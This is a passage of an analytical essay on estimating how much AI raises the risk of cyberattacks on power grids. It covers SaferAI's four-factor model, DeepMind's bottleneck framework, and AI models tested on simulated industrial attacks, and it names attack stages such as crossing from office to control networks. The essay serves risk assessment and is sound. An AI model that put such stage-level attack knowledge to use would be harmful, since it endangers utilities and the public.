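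Failure has no lasting consequences in a test either. Researchers restore the range after each run, so a model can try again, and one that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. An attacker who alerts a utility on the first attempt may not get a second, although one who attacks hundreds of utilities can tolerate many failures.

Hardly any of the tests include a physical process that can break. After an intruder destroyed the refrigeration compressors at the Israeli food producer, the replacements didn't match the originals, so engineers spent most of a week reworking the system, according to Help Net Security. A simulation would reproduce damage like this only if its designers had thought to include it.

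The tests also don't include months of waiting. Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas argues that AI's patience would help it map an industrial network quietly, since it never needs to eat or sleep. This is plausible, but a run of a few hours can't test it. An agent that stayed in a network for nine months would also have to cope with changed passwords, replaced machines and new staff.

| Quantity | Experiments | Historical cases |
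|---|---|---|
| Time | Hours of work from a known start | Months from an uncertain start, including unexplained gaps |
| Labour | Usually possible to record | Unknown for nearly every attack |
| Skill | Participants' background | Inferred from tools and methods |
| Chance of success | All attempts, on a few targets | Mostly attacks that had an effect |
| Cost | AI fees, and sometimes labour | Unknown |
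| Physical damage | Simulated, apart from one broken controller | Blackouts, lost heating and wrecked centrifuges |

The two kinds of evidence measure time so differently that combining them can produce meaningless forecasts. Symantec's lower estimate for Stuxnet, 30 person-months, is about 4,800 hours of work. A 12-hour time horizon would have to double 8.6 times to reach that, which would take 41 months at AISI's newer doubling rate and 69 at its older one. Neither result is a valid forecast of when AI could build Stuxnet alone, because the calculation treats the project as one very long programming task, when programming was only part of the work.

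Using the historical cases to design better experiments makes more sense. Judging by those cases, an experiment should start at the edge of a control network, supply incomplete and partly wrong plant documents, and score the physical result. A trial could then randomly assign half its participants to use AI and test both groups against active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues also want tests with active defenders, but warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Even with 157 participants, a trial like this could reliably detect only a large effect, and each participant would need a working industrial range and someone to defend it.

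## Expert estimates and risk models built on the historical cases

An experiment can show how fast an AI model breaks into a simulated network, but a company deciding whether to release that model needs to know how much real-world damage it might add. Risk models try to connect the two by dividing an attack into parts, estimating a number for each part with and without AI, and combining the numbers. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that few published models of this kind explain how AI's cyber capabilities would cause harm. GovAI modelled worms similar to WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread between computers in 2017 and damaged data.

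The most detailed published estimate of the risk to power grids from AI-assisted cyberattacks is probably in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. The paper estimates the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack, two of which would sabotage a grid.

### The four-factor formula

Murray and colleagues calculate the damage to expect from one kind of attack by multiplying four numbers:

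damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Their fullest example is ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by gangs rated OC3 on RAND's scale. They assume that, without AI, 10 gangs each make 200 attempts a year, each attempt has a 6.4 per cent chance of success, and each success causes about $0.8 million in damage. That comes to 128 successful attacks and about $102 million in damage a year.

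AI could raise any of the four factors, and the increases multiply. If AI raised each by half, the damage would be about five times as high. Separating the factors also lets people who disagree about the total find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers or about how often attacks work.

Murray and colleagues calculate the 6.4 per cent by estimating the chance of success at each step of an attack and multiplying these chances together, since the attack succeeds only if every step does. They divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. For example, they give the gangs a 60 per cent chance of getting in and then a 65 per cent chance of spreading to the other machines they need.

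### Small gains at every step

Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 0.6 chance of success. The whole attack then has a 0.6^5, or about 0.08, chance of success. If AI raises every step to 0.8, the overall chance rises to 0.33, more than four times as high. Raising only one step to 0.8 multiplies the overall chance by 1.33, and making that step certain multiplies it by 1.67. A model that helps a little with every step can therefore add more risk than one that helps a lot with a single step.

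Errors in the baseline multiply in the same way.

| Chance per step without AI | Overall chance without AI | Uplift if AI raises every step to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 10.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 4.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.9 |

An analyst would have to know each step's baseline to within much less than 0.1 to choose between these rows. Murray and colleagues give a range of 25 to 90 per cent for getting into a company in a ransomware attack, and the data on ransomware are far better than the data on grid attacks.

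Multiplying average chances can also give the wrong result because attackers differ in skill. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of attackers succeed at each step with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. Multiplying the average of 0.6 across the five steps gives an overall chance of about 0.08, but the actual chance is about 0.30 because nearly all the successes come from the skilled half. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one worked. That is the right question, but it is harder to answer because the expert has to imagine which attackers would have got that far.

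### Two attacks on an American grid

Both grid scenarios assume an OC4 operation, which on RAND's scale means about 100 people working for a year with $10 million. In the smaller one, the attackers target a regional electricity company with about 500,000 customers, and tens of thousands of those customers lose power for hours or days. In the larger one, the attackers open breakers at about 30 substations belonging to a company that serves several states, and about a million customers lose power. In both, the attackers gain access in advance and act during a political crisis.

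Murray and colleagues cite precedents for each main part of the attack. Their examples of entry through remote access are a 2025 flaw in Fortinet equipment and the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. Their precedent for crossing from IT to OT is Dragonfly 2.0, a 2017 campaign against Western energy companies, and their precedent for sabotage is Industroyer2.

None of these four precedents caused a blackout. Although the list of likely attackers includes Sandworm, which has caused several, the scenarios combine pieces of unrelated operations. This is a sensible way to describe a possible attack, but it provides very little evidence about how often one team would complete all the pieces in a single campaign. At most, each precedent shows that its piece can work.

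Murray and colleagues estimated the baseline numbers using data from government agencies, police, security companies and the press, and by generalising from individual cases. One expert reviewed each baseline model. Much of the data covers the two or three years before the study, which they treat as a period before attackers widely used AI.

The ransomware baseline shows how uncertain such numbers are even with plenty of data. One of its sources is a survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders, yet published averages for a ransom payment in 2024 and early 2025 ranged from about $550,000 to $2.7 million. No comparable survey exists for grid sabotage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, and that data on success rates for individual steps is rare. They publish a full set of parameters only for ransomware, so readers can't trace a particular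 estimate for grid attacks back to Industroyer2 or Dragonfly.

### Who made the grid estimates

Human experts estimated AI uplift for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against smaller companies. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They followed a version of the Delphi method, in which experts first estimate separately, then discuss their reasons and estimate again. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability, each with a range and an explanation. Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken them far longer.

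SaferAI got the uplift estimates for the grid from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it instructed to answer as five experts: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. None of the five was a power engineer or had a background in industrial control. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The estimates also depended on two tests that have little to do with grids. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real flaws in software such as web applications and programming tools. Claude had to judge how a model that could solve a given puzzle would change an attacker's chance of sabotaging an electricity company. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data link these test scores to real uplift.

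A comparison between Claude and the human panel was possible only for ransomware. Claude's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The formula multiplies three quantities, so if all three were 70 per cent too low, the total would be about 1/37 of the right value (0.3^3). The actual gap was smaller, but the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times Claude's.

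If Claude was equally cautious about the grid, the grid figures are too low compared with what the humans would have estimated. But the humans' estimates weren't reliable either. One person gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

Later work is more encouraging about using language models this way. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between models' estimates and known benchmark results. But a high correlation shows only that the estimates rise and fall with the true values. Every estimate could be a tenth of the true value and the correlation would still be perfect. Researchers can correct such an error where they know some true values, but nobody knows any for AI-assisted grid sabotage.

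### The results for the grid

In both grid scenarios, AI models from autumn 2025 raised the chance of success and the expected damage above the baseline. A hypothetical model that could solve every task in the two tests raised both further. Murray and colleagues show the size of these increases only in charts.

In its explanations for the larger grid attack, Claude consistently said that the AI of the time couldn't give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that a model that solved every test task probably could. AI systems have improved much since then, so the hypothetical model is probably now the better guide to today's systems.

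The two grid scenarios were also meant to test whether AI leads attackers to choose bigger targets. The number of groups attacking large utilities rose relative to the number attacking small ones, mainly at the higher level of capability. But successful attacks increased less against large utilities than against small ones. AI may make large targets more attractive without making them much easier to damage, but the differences could also come from how Claude answered the questions.

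Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Even for ransomware, the best documented of their nine scenarios, the middle 90 per cent of simulated results with the AI of 2025 runs from about $9 million to $1.7 billion in damage a year, a range of about 200-fold.

The method itself can produce false findings. In the scenario of espionage by a leading state, AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. Claude explained this partly by saying that AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way. But Claude also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average. For quantities, the model calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the baseline range for damage is 1 to 21, with 2 most likely, so the average is 5. If the estimate with AI has a range of 1 to 5, with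 3 most likely, its average is 3. The average has fallen by 40 per cent even though the most likely damage has risen by half. The grid estimates came from the same procedure, so a modest rise or fall in them would mean little.

Some of the assumptions instead tend to make the estimates too high. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker uses AI, that safeguards don't stop any of them, and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. If AI quadrupled an attacker's successes but only 30 per cent of attackers used it, total successes would rise by a factor of 1.9. There is no reason to expect these overestimates to cancel out the effect of Claude's caution.

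### When the baseline is zero

The formula works best for attacks that already happen. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If nobody does this today, the numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and the uplift ratio is undefined.

If an analyst replaces the zero with a small number, the uplift estimate depends on the number they choose. Suppose they expect amateurs with AI to cause one serious blackout every ten years, or 0.1 a year. The uplift is 10 if the assumed baseline is 0.01 a year, and 1,000 if it is 0.0001. The historical cases can't show which baseline is right, because 15 years without such an attack is consistent with both. Even at 0.1 a year, the rate the analyst expects with AI, there would be a 22 per cent chance of seeing no such attack in that time.

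The difference varies much less than the ratio, from 0.09 blackouts a year with the first baseline to almost exactly 0.1 with the second. For attacks nobody has carried out, an analyst should therefore report added attacks or added damage and leave the ratio out. Someone still has to estimate how many amateurs would try and how many would succeed. Murray and colleagues recognise that choosing those absolute numbers is a different task from estimating a relative change.

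SaferAI avoided the problem by excluding scenarios it considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. That was reasonable for a first study, but it means the grid results don't measure whether AI could make threats of people who pose none to a grid today, which is one of the main reasons to worry about uplift.

States present a different difficulty, because they may be able to attack but choose not to. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* argues that lowering the barriers for the most capable states would have an unclear effect on the risk of attacks that cause $100 billion in damage. These states may already have the ability to carry them out, and fear of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain them outside active conflict.

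In the four-factor formula, the number of attempts by such a state depends mainly on politics, and uncertainty about the chance of war can change the risk estimate more than AI does. Suppose AI doubles an attack's chance of success from 30 to 60 per cent. If the yearly chance of a war in which the state would attack is 1 per cent, AI raises the yearly chance of a successful attack from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. If the yearly chance of war is 5 per cent, the chance of a successful attack is 1.5 per cent even without AI.

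GovAI also thinks that a model able to help less skilled attackers cause $100 billion in damage would probably create worse dangers in other areas first. GovAI considers grid attacks that cause $10 billion in damage easier, and perhaps a more useful basis for deciding when a company must add safeguards.

### Bottlenecks and what they cost

Google DeepMind used historical cases to estimate the time and money attacks require instead of their probability. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, selected 13 damaging attacks, including Stuxnet and the 2015 attack in Ukraine. They asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the days of work and direct expenses a Google specialist of median skill would need to repeat each phase of each attack without AI. The experts also estimated the minimum a sophisticated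 attacker might need.

Rodriguez and colleagues then converted the days of work into money, using a salary of $500,000 a year. They defined a bottleneck as any phase that takes at least 10 per cent of the total resources, reasoning that AI can substantially reduce the cost of an attack only by making one of these phases cheaper.

This method makes clever use of the cases because the analyst doesn't need to know how many people the original attackers employed or how much time they wasted. The estimate is also for repeating the attack at the time the experts were consulted, rather than in 2010 or 2015. The drawback is that expert judgement replaces the missing records, and the experts could rely only on descriptions of what the attackers did.

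Preparing the attack tools was a bottleneck in nine of the cases and took 36 per cent of resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19 per cent. At the assumed salary, the average costs equal about five months of one person's work on the tools and one month on reconnaissance.

These averages are a poor guide to grid attacks. Only two of the 13 cases involved infrastructure, and the others were mostly data thefts and attacks on office computers. For nearly half the cases, a single expert made the initial estimate and a second only commented on it. One case can also dominate an average. Leaving out SolarWinds, an espionage campaign discovered in 2020, cuts the average cost of the final phase from $525,000 to $16,500.

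Murray and colleagues put more weight on likelihood than on cost because they think likelihood can also reveal bottlenecks and may suit more kinds of risk. The two measures can point to different bottlenecks. In a hypothetical $1 million campaign, building the tools costs $600,000 and nearly always works, while crossing into the control network costs $50,000 but works one time in five. Attackers therefore spend an average of $5 million per success. AI could lower that to $3.5 million by halving the cost of the tools, or to $2.5 million by doubling the chance of crossing.

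Rodriguez and colleagues define a bottleneck by the share of resources a step takes, so crossing into the industrial network, at only 5 per cent, doesn't count as one. Yet both CISA's three-month red team and the attacker at the Monterrey water utility got stuck at that step. A list of bottlenecks for industrial attacks therefore needs to account for both the resources each step takes and where attackers get stuck.

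### A stage-by-stage calculation

Bottlenecks also limit how much time AI can save. The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any real campaign.

| Stage | Months without AI | Speed-up from AI | Months with AI | Months with AI if half of building is physical testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Studying the plant | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Building and testing | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
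| Waiting | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | | 9.5 | 12.5 |

AI makes two of the stages four times as fast, but the whole campaign only 2.1 times as fast. The last column shows the result if four of the eight months of building are spent testing with real equipment, which AI can't shorten. The other four months shrink to one, so the stage takes five months and the overall speed-up falls to 1.6.

Better models would speed up the campaign less and less, because the waiting and the physical testing would still take eight months even if AI cut the time for everything else to zero. The campaign could therefore never become more than 2.5 times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

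Stages can also overlap. If the attackers study the plant and build their tools at the same time, the campaign takes 14 months without AI, and building is the longer stage. With the first set of speed-ups, the campaign takes 7.5 months, and studying the plant is the longer stage. A model that wrote code another ten times faster would then not shorten the campaign any further.

The overall result depends on how the campaign divides into stages, which records of past attacks tend to omit. In the Lviv case, about seven of the nine months passed without a dated action inside the network. Suppose AI had made the other two months of the campaign four times as fast. If the attackers spent the seven-month gap waiting for winter, the campaign would have shrunk from nine months to 7.5. If they spent it studying the heating system, and AI doubled the speed of that work, the campaign would have shrunk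 to four months. An analyst who knows only the total duration can't tell which uplift to expect.

### Is process knowledge still the bottleneck?

The most disputed number in a calculation like this is how much AI speeds up an attacker's study of the plant. Some experts think the need for process knowledge still protects most plants from serious damage, while others think attackers are already acquiring that knowledge and that AI will help them do it faster.

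ZionSiphon, the malware aimed at Israeli water plants, is the best evidence from real attacks for the first view. Its makers built many of the components but couldn't get the sabotage function to work. Forescout's experiment also gives this view some support, because Claude needed an expert's help to adapt an attack to a similar controller.

The failures in the 2016 Kyiv and TRITON attacks are weaker evidence than they seem, because both came from programming mistakes. Correcting such mistakes takes careful checking more than knowledge of a plant.

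However, a version of Claude Mythos Preview has completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, and three models usually produced successful attack plans in Frenos's tests. In Monterrey, Claude noticed a server connected to industrial equipment without its user asking about it.

Neither AISI's test nor Frenos's shows that a model can work out how an unfamiliar plant operates from incomplete and partly wrong documents, and then choose commands that cause the intended damage, so the results don't fully rebut the sceptics. The sceptics' evidence is also incomplete, because nobody knows whether ZionSiphon's makers had access to a capable model, or whether one would have fixed the faulty function.

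Much of the disagreement disappears once estimates specify the kind of harm. The attackers who locked American water utilities out of their controllers in 2026 probably needed little process knowledge, and those who stopped a turbine in Poland hadn't finished their reconnaissance. Process knowledge is probably not the bottleneck for interrupting a poorly protected service, with or without AI. It probably still is for planned damage to a well-protected plant, partly because some of the necessary facts may be known only to operators and never written down.

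The dispute affects the estimated chance of success more than the estimated time. In the illustrative campaign, assuming that AI speeds up study fourfold rather than not at all shortens the total from 12.5 months to 8. But if AI raised the chance of choosing commands that do the intended damage from 0.2 to 0.8, successful attacks would become four times as common. SaferAI's grid figures can't settle the dispute, because neither of the tests behind them measures whether a model understands an industrial plant.

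### Better as a map than as a source of numbers

The historical cases are more useful for identifying the stages of an attack in a risk model than for estimating the model's numbers. One well-documented attack is enough to show that a stage exists, but estimating how long that stage usually takes or how often it works requires dozens of attacks.

The cases also include stages that an analyst starting from office hacking would probably miss. Murray and colleagues' version of MITRE ATT&CK has 14 steps, including stealing passwords and moving between machines, but none specifically for learning how a plant works or testing on replica equipment. An analyst who started from Stuxnet or the 2015 blackout would include both, and might add trying to stop operators from restoring power. The Frontier Model Forum advises AI companies to write scenarios that specify the attacker, techniques, stages and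 estimated damage, and the cases are good material for these.

An analyst would need at least two maps, though, one for attacks on equipment exposed to the internet and another for campaigns that start in an office network. SaferAI's models follow one path for each scenario, which keeps the number of estimates manageable. But someone attacking exposed controllers skips most of the path that Industroyer's operators took. If AI mainly increases attacks of that kind, a model of the longer path could show almost no uplift while the number of damaged utilities rose.

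The record's one good numerical use is to reject a baseline that is too high. Murray and colleagues ran this kind of check on their ransomware model by comparing the total ransom income it implied, about $600 million a year, with a published estimate of $813 million. A similar check is possible for the grid. Suppose a model assumes that, without AI, five groups each attack American utilities twice a year and cause a large blackout 20 per cent of the time. That implies two large blackouts a year, or 30 in 15 years. No publicly known cyberattack has caused a large American blackout, and 30 would have been very hard to hide, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

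A record with no successful attacks can be used to rule out models that assume too high an attack rate, but not those that assume too low a rate. The record fits both a model that assumes one successful attack every 50 years and a model that assumes one every 5,000 years. For the same estimate of attacks with AI, the uplift in the second model would be 100 times as high.
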